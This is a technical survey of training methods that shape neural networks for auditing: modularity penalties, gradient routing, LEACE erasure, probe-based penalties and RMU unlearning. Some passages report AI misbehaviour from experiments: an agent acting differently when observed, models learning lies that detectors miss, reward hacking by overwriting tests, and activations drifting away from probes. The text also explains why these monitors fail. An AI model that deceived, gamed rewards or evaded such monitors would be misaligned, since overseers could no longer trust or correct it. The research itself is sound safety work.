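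Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections because, to move a computation across a layer, it would have to dismantle it in one place and rebuild it in another. Every 200 steps, the procedure therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weights and tries swapping each of them with the other neurons in its layer. It makes whichever swap shortens the connections most. A neuron keeps all its connections when it moves, so a swap doesn't change the network's function. The penalty can also shrink or delete connections, which does change the function.

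Liu and colleagues trained one network to compute two formulas, one using the second and fourth inputs and the other using the first and third. The network split into two parts with no connections between them. Accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three simpler classification tasks. On three formula-fitting tasks, the error grew by factors of about 1.3 to 11 but remained small.

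### Whether separate groups do separate jobs

Parts of a network that look separate may still work together on the same task. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. After training, the network had three visibly separate parts, but removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the parts to voters because all three contribute to each answer.

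Structure and function matched much more closely in Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They applied a version of the length penalty to small networks that learned by trial and error to move around a grid. They grouped the neurons once by their connections and once by how strongly their activations rose and fell together. The two groupings agreed more as the penalty got stronger. They then disabled one group at a time by setting its parameters to a large negative number. Disabling one group reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional grid, and disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95% in a two-dimensional grid.

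At the penalty strength where groups first appeared, the success rate fell by about 12% in two tasks with moving obstacles and by 0.8% in a key-fetching task. But the sparse networks made one flaw easy to see. A network trained to play the video game Pong kept strong connections to the opponent's position, because its opponent always followed the ball. The network would have failed against an opponent that played differently, so Soligo and colleagues retrained it without that input.

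These results suggest that a structural penalty gives parts of a network separate jobs mainly when the task splits into nearly independent parts. Moving left or right depends mostly on sideways positions, and the two formulas used different inputs. Similarly, when Filan and colleagues put two digit images side by side, networks that had to recognise two unrelated digits and add them were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks whose two digits always matched. A loan decision combines income, credit history and postcode into one score, so it may split less neatly.

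Golechha and colleagues (2024, 2025) also trained networks to form clusters that don't interact. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found smaller circuits but no increase in task specialisation. An auditor would have less to read in such a network, but still could not assume that a cluster had a single purpose. Grouping neurons can also leave each one as hard to interpret as before. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) found that a penalty on the spatial arrangement of neurons gathered them into functionally coherent clusters without making individual neurons more selective.

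Developers can instead specify what each group of neurons does. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) penalises activations using the class labels of the training examples, so the groups correspond to classes. The penalty's three terms favour similar activation patterns for inputs of the same class, different patterns for different classes, and few active neurons.

### Training a network to match a named causal structure

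*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training, which also specifies how the jobs fit together. The developers first write a causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables. For the loan model, the program might calculate "affordability" from income and debts, combine it with credit history, and approve the loan if the result is high enough. They then assign each variable to a place in the network, such as ten neurons in layer 4 for affordability.

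Each training step uses two applications. Suppose the first applicant has a good credit history but cannot afford the loan, while the second can afford it. The program refuses the first application but would approve it if given the second applicant's affordability. The network processes the first application with the ten neurons set to the values they take for the second. The penalty measures how far the network's answer is from the program's answer after the swap, which here is approval. The penalty stays low over many pairs only if the ten neurons carry affordability and affect the decision as affordability does in the program.

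When this loss is zero, the program correctly describes how the chosen parts of the network affect its answers on the inputs and swaps that the loss covers. An ordinary probe can't show this causal influence. A network that already gave the program's answers could satisfy the penalty just by moving its computation into the chosen parts. But if the network uses the postcode and the program doesn't, the penalty also pushes the network to change its decisions. The method therefore suits cases where developers know what the computation should be, but nobody can write such a program for most of what a language model does.

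### How gradient routing fixes a location

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. The method requires only labels for some of the training data, not a penalty.

Ordinary training works backwards from the loss to calculate a gradient for every component, which shows how a small change in that component would affect the loss. Gradient routing multiplies these signals by masks that depend on the training example:

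routed gradient at v = sum over the components u that v feeds of (mask × routed gradient at u × effect of v on u)

A mask of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 blocks the gradient. The masks apply only during the backward pass, so every component still takes part in computing the network's output.

For removing a capability, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. They expand the network by adding neurons to chosen layers. These neurons form the region that they will later delete.
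2. They train the network from scratch. On labelled text, they block or reduce the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn from it. On all other text, training proceeds normally.
3. They ablate the region by deleting the added neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair any damage.

Suppose the bank labels past files in which staff marked applicants down for their district, and fitting those files requires a deduction of two points. The main network and the region each produce a deduction, and the model adds them. Both deductions start at zero, and the main network and the region learn equally fast.

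| Training | Main network | Region | Deduction before removal | Deduction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Routed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Before removal, the two networks make the same decision about each applicant, so the auditor's 80 differing pairs would still differ in both. Routing only determines where in the network the deduction is made, and the decisions change only when that region is deleted.

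Real networks follow this pattern less exactly, because routing also affects how well they learn everything else. But Roland and colleagues found a clear separation using a later version of the method that they developed. They trained a network with a removable module for each of several subjects, then gradually scaled one module's contribution from zero to one. Performance on that subject rose to the level of an ordinary model, while performance on general text did not change.

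### Experiments with routed capabilities

Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and added an L1 penalty on all 32. To check the result, they trained a new decoder on only the half assigned to 5 to 9. It reproduced those digits but gave nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The new decoder did not affect the compression, so it served the same purpose as a held-out probe.

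In a language model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons did broad damage, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology texts chosen for their hazardous content and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two of the biology texts. The loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The gap was almost as large when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

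Cloud and colleagues also tested gradient routing under limited oversight. A network learned to walk to either a diamond or a ghost square on a grid, but they wanted it to reach only the diamond. They could see which square it reached in only some episodes, and the network could detect which squares they were watching. When they simply penalised the ghost visits they saw, the network learned to avoid the ghost under observation and walk to it otherwise. With gradient routing, they sent the updates from observed visits to one of two modules, depending on the square reached, and then used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares under observation, this worked about as well as other methods did with 30%. However, the task was very simple, and the method requires the remaining module to be able to act sensibly alone.

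### Placing a concept at a chosen point

Routing can also assign a concept to a direction in the activations. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-weight model and, wherever the next token was "California", let updates through only one channel of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that channel, followed by variants of the word and then tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had not been routed. Adding a single number to the channel made the model write about California.

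Concept anchoring, used in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, does something similar with penalties that pull labelled examples towards a chosen point. If activations are scaled to length 1, a simple anchor penalty could be 1 minus the activation's component along the chosen direction. If that direction is (1, 0), an example at (0.6, 0.8) has a penalty of 0.4, which falls to zero when the example reaches (1, 0). Without another penalty to keep inputs apart, unrelated examples could end up there as well.

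If the bank anchored "minority district" in layer 6, the auditor would know where to look before training began. The anchor itself need not change the model's decisions, but deleting the anchored direction would change them if the model had been using it. Because the anchor acts only on layer 6, the model could still keep a second copy of the estimate in another layer, where the deletion would not remove it.

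### Partial labels and leakage

Developers who can label unwanted data can also leave it out of training, which is called data filtering. Filtering works very well when the labels are complete, but routing has an advantage when some are missing. In the loan example, suppose the bank misses some of the biased files. With filtering, the main network learns the full two-point deduction from those files. If the bank uses routing instead, the region already supplies the deduction when the missed files appear, so the main network has little error left to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their experiments on children's stories, routing removed a topic more thoroughly than filtering whenever some of the relevant stories were unlabelled, although it also made the model worse at other stories.

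Absorption is rarely complete. The main network usually learns part of the capability too, and that part survives when the region is removed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reduced this leakage with selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Cloud and colleagues' earlier method masked the gradients of activations, which still let some weights outside the region learn from labelled text. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally, then discard the updates from labelled text to every weight outside the region. They also train the rest of the network to work without the region.

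| Training text | Parts that compute the output | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Region only |
| Labelled as ordinary | Everything except the region | Everything except the region |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

To measure leakage, they trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. They then trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the routed model had after removal. That amount was 965,000 tokens, so leakage was 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Under filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from every unlabelled token. In the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at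 most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Its loss on biology was higher than when they filtered biology articles out of the training data, and higher than when they also filtered out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Absorption would produce this result, since articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Their method needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same loss on general topics.

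A high loss could mean that the knowledge is still in the model but harder to reach, so the researchers also measured how quickly the model relearned biology. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model, as many as the model trained with the stricter filter. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's activations on unwanted text, needed only 13 million.

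Roland and colleagues extended routing to several subjects at once. Their models have a small removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and developers can switch on any combination. The researchers express each loss as the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach it. With only half of the training data labelled, the fraction on the removed subjects was 0.60 after removing modules, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Neither figure is close to zero, partly because general text teaches much of what a model needs to predict specialised text. The researchers also deliberately allowed some leakage by letting the main network learn from half of the batches of labelled text, because this made the modules more capable when switched on. With complete labels, the method closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion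 weights.

Leakage figures based on average loss may miss a narrow but important ability. The bank could check more directly by deleting the region and running the 1,000 pairs of applications again. If 15 pairs still gave different results, the network would still be using the postcode somewhere outside the region, regardless of the loss on biased files.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

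All these routing methods require training from the start, so they don't help a bank that already has a model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models. In each layer they found the eight experts the model used more for hazardous text than for general text, copied them, and weakened the originals. They then trained the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text. Two penalties on the model's choice of experts steered hazardous text towards the copies and general text away from them. Finally, they deleted the copies and used RMU to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remained.

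The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. "Further training" means training on 250 million tokens of general instruction data without life-science material.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted, no clean-up | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Clean-up alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
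| Copies deleted and clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Clean-up alone, then further training | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Copies deleted and clean-up, then further training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Clean-up, further training with copies attached, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Deleting only the copies left accuracy far above chance, because much of the knowledge had stayed in the rest of the model. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 barely changed its score, so the copies did hold some of the knowledge. Reattaching the copies to the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, which shows that they could supply the knowledge even after RMU had suppressed it elsewhere.

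Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where hazardous knowledge recovered least. In that row, the developer does the further training with the copies still attached, so that the copies absorb the relevant updates, and deletes them just before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the copies, so the row above is the closest test of what they could do. There, ordinary training on unrelated data brought Qwen3.5's score back to 63.0%, almost exactly what it was before the clean-up.

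## Penalties on what a probe can read

A network trained to learn something in one place may also learn it elsewhere. Developers can also train a network against a probe, so that the loss rises when the network keeps information the probe can read. Researchers first used this approach to remove information about attributes such as ethnicity from a network's activations. More recent studies use a probe's score to discourage lying, flattery and other unwanted behaviour in language models.

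### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal trains two networks together. An encoder turns the input into activations, and a second network, the adversary, predicts an attribute such as ethnicity from them. The adversary minimises its own prediction loss, while the encoder minimises

task loss − λ × adversary's loss

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's total loss falls when the adversary's predictions get worse. Developers usually implement this with gradient reversal, which multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. If a small increase in one of the encoder's weights would help the adversary, the reversed gradient reduces that weight.

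In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested adversarial training on text classifiers whose activations also revealed the writer's demographic attributes. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained on the finished network's activations recovered the attributes with substantially higher accuracy. This happened across several tasks, attributes and datasets, and they warned developers not to rely on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

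An adversary with chance accuracy shows only that this adversary can't read the attribute. The encoder changes at every step, so it only has to hide the attribute from the adversary's current weights, and a change of basis can be enough. A new classifier trained afterward can learn the attribute more easily because the activations stay fixed during its training.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, identified another problem: a probe also learns features that merely occur together with the attribute. Even in a setup they built to favour a probe using only the attribute's own features, the probe gave some weight to other features.

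In the loan model, for example, suppose one activation, e, is 1 for applicants from minority districts and −1 for everyone else, and another, m, is 1 for low incomes and −1 for high ones. In the auditor's sample, every applicant from a minority district has a low income and everyone else has a high one. A probe could be perfectly accurate using e alone. But the two groups lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), about 2.8 apart, compared with 2 along e, so a probe trained to separate them as widely as possible gives e and m equal weight.

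If the bank removes the direction this probe uses, only the difference e − m remains. For high-income applicants from minority districts, that difference is 2, so their ethnicity is still readable. For the two groups in the sample, it is 0, so the model can no longer tell their incomes apart, which it needs to do to make sound decisions.

### What LEACE guarantees

Developers can rule out a whole class of probes without training an adversary. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, did this for linear probes. Let X be the activations and Z the label for the attribute. The condition is that their covariance is zero:

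Cov(X, Z) = E[(X − E[X])(Z − E[Z])] = 0

where E is the average over inputs. No linear probe can then predict Z with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, a class that includes squared error and the usual loss for training classifiers. If the covariance isn't zero, some linear probe can do better.

For an attribute with two values, zero covariance means that both groups have the same average activations, so any linear probe gives both groups the same average score. If the loss is convex, replacing each group's scores with their average never increases the expected loss. Because the two averages are equal, this replacement turns the probe into a constant guess, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. If the groups' average activations differ, a linear probe fitted by least squares has a nonzero slope and predicts the attribute better than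 any constant.

To meet the condition, LEACE rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It then deletes the direction that covaries with the label and reverses the rescaling. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), this removes at most one direction for a two-valued attribute and changes the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance.

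Belrose and colleagues also give a version for cases where the label of every input is known:

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

Here Σ_XZ is the covariance of the activations with the label, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the label's variance. With two groups, the formula moves each group's average activations to the overall average. Suppose 30% of applicants come from minority districts, and one activation averages 5 for them and 3 for everyone else. The overall average is 3.6, so the formula subtracts 1.4 for the first group and adds 0.6 for the second.

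The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Suppose an activation is 0 for every applicant outside minority districts. Inside them, it is −1 for two thirds of applicants and 2 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so the activation has zero covariance with group membership. But its square is 0 for one group and positive for the other, so a nonlinear probe could identify every applicant's group. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear too, so the loan model could still use the postcode after LEACE had removed everything a linear probe could learn about it.

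*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can also remain informative when the groups' averages are equal, as measured by AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Chance is 0.5, but ranking the applicants in this example from lowest to highest activation gives 0.67. If the groups are equally large, a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 83% of applicants correctly. An auditor could find that cut-off, although training with a convex loss wouldn't.

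An attribute can also be readable in only part of the data. Suppose that among applicants with good credit, those from minority districts have higher activations than the rest, and that among applicants with bad credit, they have lower activations by the same amount. The differences cancel overall, but an auditor who looks only at applicants with good credit can read the attribute with a linear probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes the overall condition from a stricter one that must hold separately for each value of the task label.

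### Sending gradients through a probe

LEACE edits the activations of a finished network. To make a network learn to behave differently, developers can add a probe's score to the training loss. Let the score be s(h) = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is the probe's weights and b is a constant. A high score indicates the unwanted property. The total loss is L(θ) + λs(h), and its gradient is

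∇L(θ) + λJᵀw

where J records how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect each activation. The second term calculates exactly how to change the weights so that the activations move against the probe's direction. It contains no information about whether the output improves.

Penalising the size of an activation favours hiding the information it carries, because the network can shrink the activation and enlarge its outgoing weight, as it can under an L1 penalty. Suppose an activation of 1 marks an applicant from a minority district, and the next step subtracts twice that activation from the applicant's score. If the activation falls to 0.1 and the next step subtracts 20 times its value, the penalty falls by 90% but the applicant still loses two points.

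Adding a KL penalty, which keeps the output probabilities close to a reference model's, could make the problem worse. If the reference is the original loan model and the penalty covers the same applications, the penalty is zero whenever the outputs stay the same. Hiding the estimate without changing the outputs would therefore satisfy both penalties.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) avoids this conflict by applying the two penalties to different text. The model writes responses to harmful and harmless prompts, and K probes score every token. The loss is

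average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h)) + β × KL

where zₖ is probe k's score, and a positive score indicates harmfulness. A token adds nothing to the probe loss once every score is at or below −1. The KL penalty applies only to ordinary, harmless exchanges, so the model is free to change its responses to harmful requests.

The researchers used two models that readily answered harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. When the probes stayed fixed, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they updated the probes after every change to a model, harmfulness fell considerably. They compared checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on general tests.

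Updated probes also helped with honesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several.

New linear probes could still read both properties after training. For harmfulness, their AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99. These tests used existing examples, so they mainly show that the models could still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text. The models themselves produced less harmful text, which is a functional change, but an auditor's ability to train a new probe remained mostly intact.

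The new behaviour wasn't always what a developer would choose, because a probe doesn't specify a good response. At the selected checkpoints, the models explicitly refused harmful requests at most 1% of the time. They often changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced garbled text. One model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas when asked how to make a bomb. In the honesty experiment, however, responses stayed coherent.

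A probe penalty can also achieve very little. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) added one while fine-tuning models on toxic text. Toxicity rose somewhat less than without the penalty, but the penalty did no better than the baseline methods. Using the probe to choose between responses for preference learning kept toxicity easier to detect than the penalty did. After either kind of training, retrained probes were highly accurate again.

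### Using the score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses and receives a number, the reward, for each one. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, R(y) the ordinary reward and s(y) the probe's score. Training increases the expected value of R(y) − λs(y), and the usual estimate of its gradient comes from

E[(R(y) − λs(y)) × ∇ log π(y)]

The score is only a multiplier for the whole response. The gradient makes the response more or less likely, but it doesn't pass through the probe or specify a direction in which to move activations.

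For example, suppose the loan model writes two explanations for the same decision, and both receive an ordinary reward of 1. A probe for false statements scores them 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 1, their total rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. If training compares each reward with the average, the first explanation becomes less likely and the second more likely. If both explanations scored 0.8, the penalty would favor neither.

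A reward acts on what the model writes, so it favours functional change. It works better for properties that vary between responses, such as false statements, than for an estimate of ethnicity that the model makes from every application. But it doesn't guarantee the intended change, because models can learn to score well on a probe while keeping the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

If the probe reads the model being trained, s(y) also depends on the weights, and the exact gradient has another term, −λE[∇s(y)]. This is the gradient through the probe again, which reinforcement learning normally leaves out. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, the term is zero. The same response then always gets the same score, so rearranging the trained model's activations without changing its responses doesn't lower the penalty.

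Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe's score as a penalty without training the language model. Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe read the activations of a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people prefer, and they subtracted λ times the probe's score from the reward. They then generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and selected the one with the highest penalized reward.

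They trained the probe on fewer than 400 examples, and it classified 94% of test examples correctly. They chose λ so that, across responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied 0.75 times as much as the reward. If the reward typically varied by 2 points and the sycophancy score by 3, λ would be 0.5.

In the main test, a user asked for comments on 300 poems and said that they liked the poem, that they disliked it, or neither. The "positivity gap" is how often saying "I like it" made the comment more positive, minus how often saying "I dislike it" did. For one sycophantic model, those figures were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 percentage points. Choosing from more responses widened the gap with the ordinary reward from a model called UltraRM, but narrowed it with the probe penalty.

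This is good evidence that the penalty changed which responses were chosen, because a separate model, GPT-4, rated how positive they were. But choosing among 32 responses is much weaker optimisation than updating a model's weights thousands of times.

### How many lies a detector must catch

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models in a setting where undetected lies earned a higher reward than truthful answers. They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks an app's AI assistant about recent problems, and the assistant's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children.

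The lie detector was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and the researchers used it only when labelling data. They simulated labellers who preferred lies they didn't notice, and who sent an answer to a more careful labeller whenever the detector flagged it. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1.

The detector's true positive rate is the share of lies it flags. If this rate is t, a lie chosen at random is worth

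2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average. That is less than the truth's value of 1 whenever t is above one third. A model that couldn't predict which lies the detector would miss should therefore do better by being honest, even with a fairly poor detector.

The results depended on the training method. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Its rewards came from a model trained on the labels. DPO learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so it doesn't generate new ones during training. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

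| Training method | Lies flagged during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, models were overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector flagged fewer than about 70% of lies. At that rate a random lie earns an average reward of −0.1, so the models must have learned to tell lies that the detector tended to miss. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, and deception rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to exploration, since GRPO can try many answers and learn which ones score well.

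The strength of the KL penalty also made a large difference when the detector flagged about 70% of lies. A weak penalty led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector flagged about 90% of lies.

The KL penalty helped because the reference model seldom lied. A KL penalty favours whatever the reference model does on the inputs where the penalty applies, so it can support honesty in one experiment and hiding in another. If the reference were the bank's original loan model, for example, the same penalty would preserve that model's bias.

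False alarms can also increase deception. In a preliminary variant, answers flagged by the detector received a lower reward without being checked by a careful labeller. Deception rose again once the detector flagged more than 90% of lies, because it then also flagged many truthful answers. In the main experiment, Cundy and Gleave also found that a more accurate reward model led to more deception at a given detection rate. A stronger training process may therefore need a better detector.

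### Scoring on a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled claims as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes to predict these labels.

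The method has three steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When that estimate is high enough, the model reconsiders the claim. It can maintain it, retract it or correct it.
3. During training, further probes score the retraction or correction. These probes read a frozen copy of the original model. The reward multiplies their score by ratings of how readable and relevant the response is.

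The final system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only part of that came from changes in the model's ordinary answers.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less by default | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer made later statements more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolved the flagged claims | 13 |

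The results in the last two rows require running the probes after training and choosing the best of 32 proposed corrections each time. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% when it was run in the same system with its own corrections. The probes were therefore useful even without reinforcement learning, and the 58% figure overstates how much the training itself changed the model.

Several checks suggest the change was real. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't reduce errors just by saying less. The reward probes worked about equally well on the activations of the trained model and the frozen copy, which means training had not noticeably moved the features they read. Performance on most standard tests stayed about the same.

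A frozen copy can't prevent a model from finding text that the probes wrongly approve. Prasad and colleagues think that learning to correct claims was easier in their setting than learning to produce such text, but that further optimisation might change this. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, so errors common to both could make the improvement look larger than it was, although the researchers checked many results by hand.

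Developers have a financial reason to use probes despite these uncertainties. Using probes to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

### Making honest answers easier to find

A model in the hallucination study could always retract a claim, which requires less knowledge than correcting it. In other tasks, the honest answer may be hard to produce. *Steering RL Training* studies reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward without doing the task. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems in an environment that let it replace the function that tested its solution. Without any intervention, the trained model exploited this 79% of the time.

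The researchers trained a probe on examples of this kind of hacking and subtracted a penalty whenever it flagged a response, without sending gradients through the probe. Hacking fell to 0% in all three runs, even though the probe's accuracy during training was only about 80%. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, though three runs are too few to tell how reliable the probe was.

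The rewards help to explain why a 90% accurate detector can fail. A correct solution earned 3 points, any properly formatted response earned another 0.5, and the penalty was 3. A hack passes the test that the model has replaced, so it earns 3.5 when undetected and 0.5 when detected. Its average reward is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but incorrect solution gets a reward of only 0.5. If the model rarely finds correct solutions, hacking still gets a higher average reward than trying to solve the problem honestly. A penalty of 4 would lower the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also do more harm when the detector flags honest solutions.

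Wong, Engels and Nanda extended these experiments to ten runs per setting in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They estimate that an honest attempt earns an average reward of about 1.25 if the model solves 35% of problems and the detector wrongly flags 10% of attempts. By the same calculation, a model that solved only 20% would earn 0.8 for honest attempts, no more than by hacking.

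Easier problems reduced hacking. Without a detector, every run learned to hack when the model initially solved 20% of the problems, but only 60% of runs did when it initially solved 49%. Hacking also began about 70 training steps later on the easier set. Developers can thus make honesty more likely by changing the task, without improving the detector.

Probes did less well in the longer experiments. Wong and colleagues trained their main probe on datasets other than the programming task, and the model still learned to hack in most runs. A probe trained on hacks from the same environment suppressed hacking, as in the earlier study. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because the model couldn't learn to predict their random errors.

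These probes read the activations of the model being trained, not a frozen copy. To check for changes, the researchers used a probe to score the same responses on the trained model and the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main probe's score averaged 0.24 lower on the trained model. In new runs with the probe that suppressed hacking, the score was 0.32 lower. A model's activations can therefore change during training with a reward even when no gradient passes through the probe, and a low rate of bad behaviour doesn't show that the probe still works.

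Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them prevented this drift, but in some runs the model still learned to hack. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but when the penalty increased with the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only incorrect answers.

Wong and colleagues then used easier tasks, made detection more sensitive and discarded flagged responses. In a medical chat task where the model learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses, these changes together reduced such agreement by 22.4 percentage points compared with no detector, while performance fell by 1.2 points. In a biography-writing task, invented facts fell by only 9 points. The probe there had caught 68% of bad responses in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to invent facts.

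## Penalties on activations meant to change behaviour

Training against a probe requires labelled examples of the unwanted property. Developers can instead choose a target for the activations, such as those the model produces on a different prompt, and penalise the distance from it. Researchers have used such targets to make models forget hazardous knowledge, deceive less and agree less often with users' mistakes. If bad behaviour becomes rarer in tests, the model may have lost whatever produced it, or may only have stopped using it on the tested inputs. Further training can help distinguish these cases, because a model that still has the knowledge usually needs less training to show it again than a model that never had it needs to learn it.

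### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions that approximate hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They also proposed a way to remove such knowledge, which later researchers know as RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning. Its loss acts on one chosen layer:

forget loss = average over hazardous text of ‖h − (h₀ + c·u)‖²

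retain loss = average over ordinary text of ‖h − h₀‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h is the layer's activations in the model being trained, h₀ is the original model's activations on the same text, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. On hazardous text, training moves the activations from h₀ in the direction u, by a distance set by c. For example, if h₀ is (2, 1), u is (0, 1) and c is 5, the target is (2, 6). On ordinary text, the target is h₀. Li and colleagues first calculated u by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject from those for "You are a novice at" it. The version that later studies tested uses a random direction for u.

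The method reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions almost to the 25% expected from guessing, with a small drop in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Zephyr also lost much of its accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which Li and colleagues had wanted to preserve.

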